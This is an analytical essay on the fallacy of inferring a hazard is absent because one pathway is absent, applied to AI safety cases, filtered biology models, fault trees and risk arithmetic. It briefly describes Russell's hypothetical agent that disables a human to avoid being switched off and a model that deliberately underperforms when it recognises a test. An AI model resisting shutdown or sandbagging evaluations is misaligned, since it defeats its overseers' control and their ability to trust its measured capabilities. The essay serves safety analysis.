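# Inferring that a hazard is absent because one known pathway to it is absent

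## The inference and the safety cases in which it appears

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, when Britain introduced them for its nuclear industry. Developers of advanced AI have taken a serious interest in the method since 2024. In some safety cases, the evidence is that one pathway to a harm is absent, and the conclusion is that the harm will not happen. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what else could cause the harm.

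An argument about language models and biology has this shape:

1. If a model has memorised dangerous biological knowledge, it can help a novice do harm.
2. This model's developer filtered such knowledge out of the training data, and the model has not memorised it.
3. Therefore the model cannot help a novice do harm.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. A language model can use text it is given as well as what it learned in training, so a novice could paste in a research paper, or connect the model to a search tool, and ask for an explanation. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built models of this kind and report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that the models could still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it.

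*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had already described this reasoning as the "promise" of unlearning, a family of methods for removing chosen knowledge from a model. The promise is that a model without the malicious capability cannot serve the malicious purpose. That is nearly true by definition, but unlearning removes knowledge only from the model's parameters, and the paper also counts as the model's knowledge whatever is in its prompt or in documents it can retrieve. In the paper's toy example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model but leaves "cat", "big" and "striped", which the model needs for other animals. A user can then reintroduce the concept by describing a big, striped cat. The same would happen with a model that had never encountered tigers in training, so better unlearning would not prevent it.

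O'Brien and colleagues partially defended the conclusion in a footnote. They argued that if a search tool can fetch the dangerous text, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This differs from the argument above because they accepted that the other route is open, but claimed that little extra harm would come through it. Their claim depends on how much AI helps people with material they could find anyway. In a LessWrong post in autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) called the footnote a mistake that relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien already knew how to program, but still reported "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate experiments.

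### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A hazard is the harmful outcome, or the state leading to it, that a safety case is meant to rule out or make unlikely. Many safety engineers use the word more narrowly for a potential source of harm, and call the occurrence itself a hazardous event. A pathway is a sequence of conditions and events sufficient to cause the hazard. A condition is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome or, in practice, makes it likely, and necessary if the outcome cannot occur without it.

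The Fallacy Files page *Denying the Antecedent* gives the counterexample of a king who will not be beheaded but will still die some day. Beheading is sufficient for a king's death, but not necessary. Memorised knowledge has the same role in the biology argument, where it is sufficient for the hazard but not necessary.

Logicians distinguish four ways of arguing from an "if ... then" statement. In the table, A is a known cause and H is the hazard.

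| Form | Conditional | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then H | A | H | Yes |
| Modus tollens | If H then A | Not A | Not H | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | If A then H | H | A | No |
| Denying the antecedent | If A then H | Not A | Not H | No |

Modus tollens and denying the antecedent both infer "not H" from "not A", where H is the hazard and A is the known pathway to it. They differ only in the direction of the conditional. Modus tollens uses "if H then A", which makes A necessary for the hazard, so the absence of A rules the hazard out. Denying the antecedent uses "if A then H", which makes A sufficient for the hazard, so the hazard could still arise another way when A is absent. The two conditionals are easy to confuse in ordinary prose, where "memorised knowledge makes a model dangerous" can be read as either.

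The conclusion of an invalid argument can still be true, but the premises as stated do not guarantee it. Fallacy Files cautions that someone who appears to deny the antecedent may be relying on an unspoken "only if", and adding that premise can make the argument valid. The fair question about a safety case is therefore whether A really is necessary or, if not, whether something has closed the other pathways too.

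### The argument as a fault tree

Engineers diagram the pathways to a hazard with a fault tree, which places an unwanted event at the top and traces it back to its causes through gates. Any one of the causes under an OR gate is enough to produce the event above, while an AND gate requires all of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists fault tree analysis among the techniques traditional engineering uses to identify hazards systematically.

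For the filtered model, let the top event H be that the model gives a novice dangerous biological information. Directly beneath it sits an OR gate with three inputs. The model may have memorised the information in its original training (M). Someone may have taught it the information afterwards by fine-tuning, that is, by further training on a smaller set of texts (F). Or the information may arrive while the model is in use. That last input is itself the output of an AND gate, since it takes both a text that contains the information (T) and a model able to make sense of it (U). In symbols:

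H = M or F or (T and U)

Filtering deletes M but leaves F or (T and U), so the top event, H, is still possible. If T is deleted instead, the AND gate gives no output, because without a text it doesn't matter how well the model reads. H is still possible in that case too, because M and F remain. Denying the antecedent treats the OR gate at the top of the tree as an AND gate.

The branches for fine-tuning and supplied text match two exceptions in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper on the misuse of safety techniques, which states that a model cannot produce information absent from its pretraining without later instruction or extra context. A branch can also become harder to exploit without being eliminated. Fine-tuning restores a subject less readily after filtering than after unlearning, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*,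 report that suppressing the subject during pretraining makes restoring it harder still, by a factor of more than twenty in one comparison with filtering alone. This improves safety, but F stays in the tree.

If every pathway had depended on a single condition, the absence of that condition would have ruled them all out. General competence in biology might be such a condition, but it also makes the model useful to honest biologists, which is the difficulty that the tiger and its stripes illustrate.

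### AI safety cases in 2025 and 2026

Most AI safety cases and templates are built from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is material such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is a good example, and later work builds on it. Its top-level claim is that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this claim down into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model would enable a person without technical training to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses proxy tasks for that ability, in this case "capture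 the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The test results should fall below a set threshold.

The template also has a place for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt part of the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they challenge the claim itself, the quality of the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. An overlooked pathway usually challenges the inference, because the test results may all be accurate and still not support the conclusion.

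Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute began a research programme on them in 2024. Drawing on their background in safety engineering, they criticise much of the AI literature for presenting a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it completed its tests without crashing. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers build a conventional system to a specification, while developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, and new behaviour may appear with a new prompt, tool or round of fine-tuning. A list of pathways drawn up before release may therefore become outdated even if nobody made a mistake.

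Three kinds of argument recur in these documents. An inability argument is that the system lacks a capability the harm would require. A control argument is that safeguards around the system would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it. An alignment argument, which Goemans and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, is that the system would reliably behave well even if it were able to do harm.

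*Safety Cases* (2024) explains inability, control, and trustworthiness arguments by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). An infant lacks something that every method of theft requires. A robber's lack of a crowbar is a much weaker reason to leave the diamond where it is, because he could use another method. The biology argument has the same weakness, since it rules out only one pathway.

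Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments, openly or implicitly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would do the same, but expressed doubt that this could last as capabilities grew. Shah, Irpan and colleagues wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that Google DeepMind tests a model for dangerous capabilities and would typically use the results to argue that misuse is implausible and that no mitigations are required. For the risk of a model acting against its developer's intent, they judged an inability case adequate for the models of the time, but warned that such cases might soon stop applying.

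The inference from a missing pathway is most natural in inability arguments, because their evidence is always that something is absent. A control argument can fail in the same way if its author shows that a safeguard blocks one route but overlooks the others.

### Where the conditional hides

The biology argument is easy to fault when it is set out in three numbered lines, but it seldom appears that way in safety cases. The "if ... then" statement it depends on tends to sit inside some other decision, where a reviewer may not think to look for it.

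The inference can appear in the threat model, the account of who might do harm and how. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If a system cannot enable even these, they reason, "it is unlikely that there is another area of high concern". This assumes that any system able to enable serious harm could also enable the easiest scenario. The assumption is plausible if systems with more sophisticated abilities also have the simpler ones. It fails for a system that is of little use to beginners but speeds up one difficult task for an expert. Goemans and colleagues also ask developers to justify their choice of risk models, and they concede that some methods of attack may be secret.

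The same template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. The two are opposites, so together they cover every attack, but only because everything unforeseen counts as "novel". The claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests on plans to monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that this attaches evidence directly to a claim with no argument in between. That argument would have contained the missing conditional. When Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the template with invented details, they stated such premises explicitly, which lets a reviewer challenge them. For instance, to conclude that a developer could detect a novel attack and withdraw the model within seven days, they had to add that each stage of the response follows the last without delay.

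The inference can also be hidden in the choice of tests. Under the template, proxy tasks are adequate if failing them implies that the risk model is of no concern. Evaluators can usually show only that performance on the tasks correlates with the real ability, so a model that passes is a worry. The safety conclusion requires that a dangerous model would pass. A closed-book biology exam may be an excellent test of memorised knowledge, but a low score is no evidence about how the same model would do with the textbook open. Shah and colleagues give an example from testing for misuse. The "naive" argument is that if a company's own testers cannot cause a stand-in for harm with a model, outsiders cannot cause the real harm. They add that this argument needs support, because an outsider may try much harder.

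Finally, the conclusion may be broader than the premises support. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group behind the filtered models, starts from the intuition that even a model stripped of its safeguards is unlikely to be helpful "if it is entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge". The post later reports that the filtered models performed almost as well as an unfiltered one when given the relevant text. These models are ignorant only in the sense that their parameters lack the knowledge, and that kind of ignorance does not show that a model is unlikely to be helpful. The headline of a University of Oxford press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025), goes further. Its text describes how well the models resisted further training but omits the result about supplied text.

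A more recent case concerns a far more capable model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, reports that after the company removed cybersecurity data from training, the model scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions. O'Brien cites the announcement to support a worry that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. Moonshot claimed a reduction, and the scores support that claim. But a model that scores 81% can still hack, so anyone who took the news to mean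 that it cannot would be reasoning from a false premise.

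## What must be added to make the inference valid

An argument that denies the antecedent becomes valid if it adds either of two premises. One is that the hazard cannot occur without the missing condition. The other is that a list of pathways is complete and every pathway on it is absent. Each premise is a new claim, and evidence that one known pathway is absent does not support it.

### Making the missing condition necessary

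Call the missing condition N. The repaired argument is a case of modus tollens:

1. If H occurs, N is present.
2. N is absent.
3. Therefore H does not occur.

This is valid because if H occurred, N would be present by line 1, which contradicts line 2. The argument does not use the original conditional, "if A then H". A developer may have excellent evidence that memorised knowledge makes a model dangerous and still have no evidence for line 1.

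For the filtered biology model, the obvious choice for N is memorised knowledge. Line 1 then becomes the claim that a model can give a novice dangerous information only if it memorised that information in its original training. This makes the argument valid, but O'Brien and colleagues' tests with supplied text show that the premise is false.

Another condition might work better. The filtered model's fault tree had three branches: memorised information (M), fine-tuning (F), and a supplied text (T) that the model can understand (U).

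H = M or F or (T and U)

No letter appears in all three branches, so none of these conditions is necessary for H. That changes if the hazard is more specific. Suppose H means explaining the information and correcting a novice's mistakes, not just passing the information on. Reciting a text would no longer be enough, so every branch would need U:

H = (M and U) or (F and U) or (T and U) = U and (M or F or T)

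Every pathway to H now requires U, so the absence of U would rule out H. However, H no longer covers a model that recites a dangerous protocol word for word, so the safety case needs a separate argument about that. The developer also has to show that U is absent, and filtering was only meant to remove M.

A single case of H without N refutes line 1. Failing to find one supports line 1 only as far as the search was thorough, so an author should also explain why the hazard could not occur without N, for instance from a physical law or from the definition of the hazard. Even then, it is easy to mistake a usual condition for a necessary one. Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, give the example that a struck match will light unless it is wet or the room has no oxygen. Oxygen in the room is not strictly necessary, however. Burning needs an oxidiser, which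 is usually air, but match heads contain potassium chlorate, which gives off oxygen when heated, so a match can flare briefly in pure nitrogen.

An author might instead check the known pathways and find that each needs N. This is useful evidence, but an unknown pathway might not need N, so line 1 would depend on the list of pathways being complete.

### Closing every pathway on a list

The other repair makes that dependence explicit. Let P1 to Pn be the listed pathways:

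1. If H occurs, at least one of P1 to Pn has operated.
2. P1 has not operated, nor has P2, and so on up to Pn.
3. Therefore H does not occur.

Line 1 is the completeness claim. The argument is again modus tollens, with "at least one listed pathway has operated" as the necessary condition for the hazard. An author who lists n pathways needs evidence that each one has not operated and that the list is complete, which makes n + 1 premises.

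For the filtered model, the developer has to show that M, F and "T and U" are all false. Tests that supply no text give evidence about M. The developer can rule out F only by preventing anyone from fine-tuning the model on the missing subject. It can rule out "T and U" either by keeping dangerous texts away from the model or by showing that the model cannot understand them. A company that runs the model on its own servers could attempt this by restricting fine-tuning, leaving out the search tool and screening the documents that users upload. It would need to test each measure against people trying to get around it. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot enforce any of these measures, because anyone with the files can fine-tune the model or paste in a text. The argument then fails at line 2, however good the filter is.

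The list of pathways may also be incomplete. A capable model might work out a missing fact from the ordinary biology that the filter left in its training data, without having memorised the fact, been fine-tuned on it or been given it in a text. Pathways can also combine, as when a model remembers half of a procedure and a user supplies the other half in a document that passes the screen because it is harmless by itself. A systematic hazard analysis, records of past incidents, and outsiders whom the developer pays to look for an unlisted route can all provide evidence that the list is complete, but they can't prove it. An author could make the list complete by definition by adding a branch for "any other way", but would then have to show that every other way is closed.

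A reviewer can raise the same objection after either repair. *Denying the Antecedent: Its Effective Use in Argumentation* (Stone, 2012) gives the example of an argument that a politician called Smith would be a good candidate for governor if he were honest, but he is not honest, so he is not a good candidate. A critic can reply that Smith's economic expertise might make him a good candidate anyway. Adding the premise that only honest people are good candidates makes the argument valid, but the critic can make the same reply to the new premise. Similarly, "what about supplied text?" is an objection to the inference in the original biology argument and to a premise in the repaired one. The repair helps the reviewer point to the sentence that is wrong.

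### Harm by one route and harm by any route

The absence of A supports one conclusion by itself. If harm occurs by route A, then A is present; A is absent; therefore no harm occurs by route A. This argument is valid, and its first premise is true by definition. The mistake is to prove this narrow conclusion and report the broad one, that no harm occurs. This can happen even when every statement in the technical part of the safety case is true, if someone drops the words "by route A" when writing the summary.

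The scope of a conclusion can also widen when the setting changes. Godden and Zenker use the sentence "if its battery is dead, the car won't start". Someone who learns that the battery is fine may infer that the car will start. That inference is reasonable for a new, well-maintained car, because little else is likely to be wrong, but not for one that has stood in a field for ten years. The premises are the same in both cases, but the cars differ in their general condition, which neither premise covers. A safety case for a model without internet access may likewise be sound until someone connects the model to a search tool. Barrett and colleagues, following a scheme from the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, call such problems "interior doubt", meaning doubt about a step that is logically valid but not sound in the context of use.

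### Hearing "if" as "only if"

These mistakes are easy to make partly because people often hear "if" as "only if". Godden and Zenker trace this point to Aristotle, who observed that people know rain wets the ground and wrongly infer from wet ground that it has rained. The linguists Geis and Zwicky named the habit conditional perfection in 1971. Their example was "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Most listeners infer that they will get nothing if they don't mow the lawn, although the sentence doesn't rule out the speaker also paying them to clean the car.

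The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be as informative as the occasion requires. If washing the car also earned five dollars, the speaker would have mentioned it. Stone discusses a similar defence by Moldovan, who imagines a father telling his child that basketball is allowed if the homework gets done. Moldovan considers it rational for the child to infer that there will be no basketball without homework.

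In both examples the speaker decides what will happen, and so knows all the conditions. Nobody is in that position with a hazard. When a researcher writes that a model can help a novice if it has memorised dangerous knowledge, a reader may reasonably infer that the researcher had no other route in mind, but that is only indirect evidence of how many routes there are.

### Whether authors really commit the fallacy

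Burke (1994), in *Denying the Antecedent: A Common Fallacy?*, doubted that published authors often deny the antecedent. Burke checked 81 books, nearly all logic textbooks. Of these, 44 mention the fallacy, and 17 describe it as common, tempting or easy to confuse with valid reasoning. Yet the books and a number of articles yielded only nine real passages in which anyone had alleged the fallacy, since textbook authors mostly invent their examples.

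Burke's main example is also invented: capital punishment would be justified if it deterred murder, but it doesn't, so it isn't. Burke reads the opening conditional as a preface, not a premise. Speakers use it to show that they have no objection in principle and would change sides if the punishment worked. The argument itself has one stated premise, that capital punishment does not deter murder, and one unstated premise, that it is unjustified if it does not deter murder. With both premises, the argument is a valid modus ponens. Burke holds that fairness requires critics not to prefer the fallacious reading unless the evidence favours it, and found no real passage where it did.

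Reading a safety case this way means assuming that its author intended the missing premise, that there is no hazard without A, but not that the author has evidence for it. Adler, whose work Stone discusses, adds that someone may say "if" and mean "only if" because they confuse the two. The charitable reading then moves the mistake from the inference to the premise, where it is just as harmful.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2016), in *Denying the Antecedent: The Fallacy That Never Was, or Sometimes Isn't?*, object to Burke's sample because textbooks favour passages whose grammar displays the form of the argument, which is where a writer would be most likely to notice the error. A person can commit the fallacy without writing "if". As a real case, they cite Bertrand Russell's reply to the argument that people ought to believe in God because they will behave badly otherwise. Russell said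 that many of the worst people in history were believers, and named Henry VIII. The argument claimed only that belief is necessary for good behaviour, whereas a wicked believer would refute the claim that belief is sufficient for it. Henry is a counterexample only if "unbelievers behave badly" implies that believers behave well, and drawing that inference is denying the antecedent.

This is a better guide to safety cases than Burke's survey, because safety-case authors seldom state the conditional outright. But neither paper measures how often the fallacy occurs. Burke had nine passages, and Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald needed only a few examples to make their point.

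Godden and Walton (2004), in *Denying the Antecedent as a Legitimate Argumentative Strategy*, instead ask what the move accomplishes in a conversation. Suppose a proponent argues that A is true and that A implies C, so C is true. A respondent accepts that A implies C but denies A. Godden and Walton consider this legitimate as long as the respondent concludes only that the proponent has not established C, but not that C is false. The two conclusions differ in what "not" applies to, and "it is not established that C" is much weaker than "it is established that not C". The denial returns the burden of proof to the proponent, who has to find another reason for C or give it up.

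Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald reply that this is just attacking an opponent's premise, which nobody ever thought fallacious. Concluding "you have not established C" is different from concluding "not C". They seem right, and Godden and Walton themselves agree that the form is fallacious when someone uses it to prove that C is false.

Who has the burden of proof still matters for AI safety. Suppose a critic says a model is dangerous because it has memorised a body of knowledge, and the developer shows that it has not. In a public debate, the developer has answered the critic, who must now find another reason. In a safety case, however, the developer has to establish that the system is acceptably safe, and answering one critic does not do that, even if the critic has nothing more to say.

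Stone thinks Godden and Walton concede too much and that the form has inductive strength: if A was a reason to believe C, then losing A is a reason to believe C is probably false. Stone borrows an example from a logic textbook, in which Carl would be guilty of a felony if he had embezzled college funds, but he did not embezzle them. He might have committed some other felony, but most people have not, so it is reasonable to think him innocent.

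Godden and Zenker answer that the example works only because other felonies are rare, a fact that is not part of the argument. The absence of A makes "not C" more likely than not only if the probability of C without A is below one half, and the premises do not specify that probability. They accept Stone's point that adding a premise only moves the problem, but they deny that this vindicates the original argument, since both versions depend on the same unstated fact. Stone's weaker claim, that a missing pathway can be evidence of safety, is compatible with their answer, though the strength of that evidence depends on the probabilities. For a safety case, "more likely than not" would be far too low a standard.

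### A test case: AI and the drive to dominate

In September 2019, Scientific American's blog network published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. Zador and LeCun argued that people greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance. Their main reason, given in the subtitle, is that AI never needed to evolve, and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate others.

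In its fallacious form, the argument is that evolution by natural selection can give a creature a survival instinct, AI did not evolve, and therefore AI has no survival instinct. Burke would look for a fairer reading, such as that the remark about evolution may only explain where the human drive came from. The argument then rests on an unstated premise that nothing acquires such a drive except by evolving. This reading makes the argument valid and fits the "so" in the subtitle well.

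Godden and Walton's account suggests another reading. Some people fear a takeover because they think intelligence brings a desire for power, as it seems to have done in humans. Zador and LeCun deny the connection. If they are only rebutting this argument, they don't need the premise that evolution is the only source of such a desire. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, describes the optimists' conclusion in roughly these terms, as there being "no reason to suppose" that AI will develop such drives. But Zador and LeCun also conclude that people overestimate the threat, and rebutting one argument for the threat is not enough to establish a claim about its size. Burke's reading therefore fits better, and the argument depends on that hidden premise.

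Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, attacked that premise in the online exchange that followed, which a forum post preserves as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the debate, quotes Russell's example of an agent in a simple mathematical model that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A "human" in the model may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell points out that the agent's best strategy includes pressing the button, although the agent has no survival instinct or wish for power.

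Let r be the reward for the coffee and p the probability that the human switches the agent off first. The agent's expected reward is (1 − p)r if it leaves the button alone and r if it presses the button, so pressing gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero. This assumes that pressing doesn't reduce the reward. If pressing reduced it by k, the agent would press only when pr was greater than k.

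Russell's example refutes the premise that self-protective behaviour can come only from evolution. This holds whether we read Zador and LeCun as reasoning invalidly or as relying on a hidden premise, as Stone's point about repaired arguments would suggest. The example does not show how likely a real AI system is to behave this way, since real systems have more complicated objectives and designers can try to penalize interference. Zador and LeCun could still defend their conclusion on those grounds, but their argument would then be about design rather than where AI came from.

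The other premise, that AI does not evolve, may also stop being true. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) finds it strange that the debate about catastrophic risk focuses on instrumental convergence and pays so little attention to natural selection among AI systems. Natural selection could still shape AI in the future even though it did not in the past. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, a later assessment, agrees more often with Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but finds some good points on LeCun and Zador's side and much confusion throughout the debate.

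### Deductive and inductive steps in safety cases

Safety engineers also disagree about how much a step in a safety case should prove. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) observe that many steps in current practice are inductive, meaning the smaller claims strongly support the larger one but do not guarantee it. They want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". One of their main examples is a step that goes through a list of hazards. Making it deductive requires evidence that the list is complete and that what holds for each item holds for the whole. These conditions go in a side claim, an additional premise that reviewers can challenge separately.

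Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that if the smaller claims merely suggest the larger one, either the step is fallacious or some claims are missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. For a list of hazards, a side claim has to state that the analysts have identified all of them and considered them both separately and in combination. As evidence, they would accept that the analysts diligently followed a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They do not expect certainty, but the premises have to be plausible, and the author has to have searched thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection would change the decision.

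Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that making a safety argument deductive gains much. Most safety cases, according to Graydon, reason that because the analysts looked for hazards adequately and every hazard they found is under control, every hazard is under control. An accident from an unidentified hazard would refute that conclusion. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" makes the argument deductive, but Graydon objects that this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Graydon also surveyed twenty papers that propose formalising safety arguments or similar ones, in various senses of "formal", and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them.

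Bloomfield and Rushby's evidence for the side claim, a diligent hazard analysis, is nearly the same as Graydon's first premise, and the uncertainty is just as large in both versions. For an argument from a missing pathway, however, the explicit side claim has a clear advantage. Authors tend to leave out the statement "there is no other pathway", and a reviewer who sees it can ask for the evidence. The risk is that a flat statement such as "all hazards have been identified" looks more certain than the analysis behind it.

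Assurance 2.0 lets authors who cannot support the side claim early in a project attach a placeholder side claim saying that something is missing. The placeholder stays visible until someone replaces it. Bloomfield and Rushby do something similar in an example about a statistical model of a system's reliability. They identify two sources of doubt about the model, admit that they are not sure these are the only ones, and add a third item called "other doubts". According to a page by Rushby, reviewers have since used Assurance 2.0 to restructure Google DeepMind's inability case.

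Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) remark in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the conditions in side claims are often the main source of remaining doubt. They describe a cautious calculation that adds up the doubts about the premises and subtracts the total from 1 to give a minimum confidence in the conclusion. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that each of three pathways is closed, but only 70% confident that there are no others. The doubts of 1%, 1%, 1% and 30% total 33%, so the argument guarantees only 67% confidence. Further work on the three known pathways could raise this to 70% at most. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the calculation for general use, because in a large safety case the doubts add up until the result is too low to be informative.

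Counting resolved objections doesn't show that the list of objections is complete. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method by Goodenough and colleagues that scores a safety case by how many defeaters (reasons for doubt) its authors have resolved out of those they have listed. Confidence rises as they list and resolve more defeaters, although the method does not define by how much. A safety case with ten listed defeaters, all resolved, gets a perfect score even if the one that matters is an eleventh that nobody thought of.

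## How much a missing pathway lowers the risk

How much a missing pathway lowers the risk depends on probabilities that the argument's premises leave out, as Godden and Zenker objected. An analyst who has estimates of these probabilities can calculate the answer in a few lines, but getting good estimates is much harder.

### Adding up the pathways

Suppose that a system can cause a hazard H by n pathways, and that pathway i operates with probability pᵢ in a year of use. Suppose also that the pathways are independent, so that whether one operates has no bearing on the others. The year passes without H only if none of them operates, so

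P(H) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ... (1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means "multiply together for every i". If there are three pathways, with probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, the total risk is 1 − 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 9.7%. If the developer closes the 6% pathway, the risk falls to 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or about 4.0%. That is a large improvement, but it is nowhere near zero. Closing the 1% pathway instead would leave 8.8%. In either case the developer could truthfully report having closed a known pathway, so the report by itself reveals little about the remaining risk.

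Adding the three probabilities gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the years in which two pathways operate. The error shrinks as the probabilities do. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calculates the failure probability for a pair of valves in two ways. Adding the probabilities of the single failures gives 8 in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities along every combination that works gives almost exactly the same figure but takes considerably more effort.

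Engineers find the pathways in a fault tree by looking for its minimal cut sets. NASA defines a minimal cut set as a smallest set of basic events that together bring about the top event. The filtered biology model has three: {M} (memorised knowledge), {F} (fine-tuning) and {T, U} (a supplied text that the model can understand). The handbook also defines a minimal path set, a smallest set of events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. The filtered model has two, {M, F, T} and {M, F, U}, so showing that the hazard is impossible requires ruling out three events, and filtering addresses only M. If every pathway needed the same event, that event alone would be a path set, and ruling it out would be enough.

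AI developers rarely have numbers to put into the formula. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that public attempts to estimate AI risk are largely limited to measuring what models can do. They regard a capability score as an input to a risk model, since it often leaves out how attackers behave, what they target and exactly how the harm would occur. A low score on a biology exam is some evidence about the probability of one pathway, but it doesn't measure that probability directly.

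### Finding that A is absent

Often the developer has not closed a pathway but has looked for one and found it missing. Bayes' theorem gives the risk that remains. Let A be the presence of the known pathway, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(H | not A) = P(H) × P(not A | H) / P(not A)

If 100 of 1,000 comparable systems will cause harm and 300 have A, then P(H) is 10% and P(A) is 30%. If 95 of the 100 harmful systems have A, the other 5 are among the 700 systems without it, so the risk for a system without A is 5 in 700, or about 0.7%. If only half of the harmful systems have A, 50 are among the 700, and the risk is about 7.1%. Learning that A is absent therefore cuts the risk by a factor of fourteen in the first case but by less than a third in the second.

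The inference is stronger the closer A is to being necessary for harm. If all 100 harmful systems have A, the risk without it is zero, and the argument is modus tollens. If 30 of them have A, the same share as among systems in general, the absence of A carries no information and the risk stays at 10%.

How dangerous A is makes little difference to how much its absence lowers the risk. Suppose A is sufficient to cause harm, but only 10 of the 1,000 systems have it. If 90 of the 990 systems without A are also harmful, the absence of A lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.1%. A developer who proved that A always causes harm would therefore learn almost nothing about systems that lack it.

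Godden and Zenker give a more extreme example, a lottery in which a winning ticket must match six numbers out of 49. Someone who learns that the first number on a ticket is right has ruled out one way of losing, but the odds against winning are still nearly two million to one, because the other five must match too.

Tests are also imperfect. Suppose a test for A misses it one time in five, never raises a false alarm, and gives a result that depends only on whether A is present. Of the 1,000 systems, the 700 without A pass, as do 60 of the 300 with it, for a total of 760. If 95 harmful systems have A, 19 of them pass, along with the 5 harmful systems without A. The risk for a system that passes is therefore 24 in 760, or about 3.2%. If 50 harmful systems have A, 10 of them pass, along with the 50 without A, and the risk is 60 in 760, or about 7.9%.

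| Share of harmful systems that have A | Risk if A is absent | Risk if the test finds no A |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 2.6% |

A better test for A helps a lot in the 95% row but very little in the 50% row, where the developer would do better to look at other pathways.

The assumption that the result depends only on A may be wrong. A model might recognise a test and perform badly on purpose, and the models most likely to do this might also be the most dangerous. If the test misses two in five of the harmful systems that have A, but only one in five of the harmless ones that have it, the 3.2% rises to 5.5%.

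### Common causes

Pathways to the same hazard are seldom independent. Suppose only a determined attacker can use the three pathways in the earlier example, and such an attacker turns up one year in five. In those years the pathways succeed with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, which still average 6%, 3% and 1% over all years. The total risk is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.95), or about 8.7%, and closing the largest pathway leaves about 3.9%. These totals are close to those for independent pathways.

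The common cause matters more once the developer has evidence of it. In a year with an attacker, the two remaining pathways carry a risk of about 19%, which is five times the average. If someone tries the closed pathway and fails, the safeguard has worked, but the developer has also learned that there is an attacker that year, so it would be a mistake to record the attempt only as evidence of safety.

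When pathways share a common cause, finding that one did not operate lowers the risk more than closing it does. Closing the largest pathway leaves a 3.9% risk from the other two. In years when the largest pathway was open but did not operate, the risk from the other two is about 2.9%, because those years are more likely to have had no attacker.

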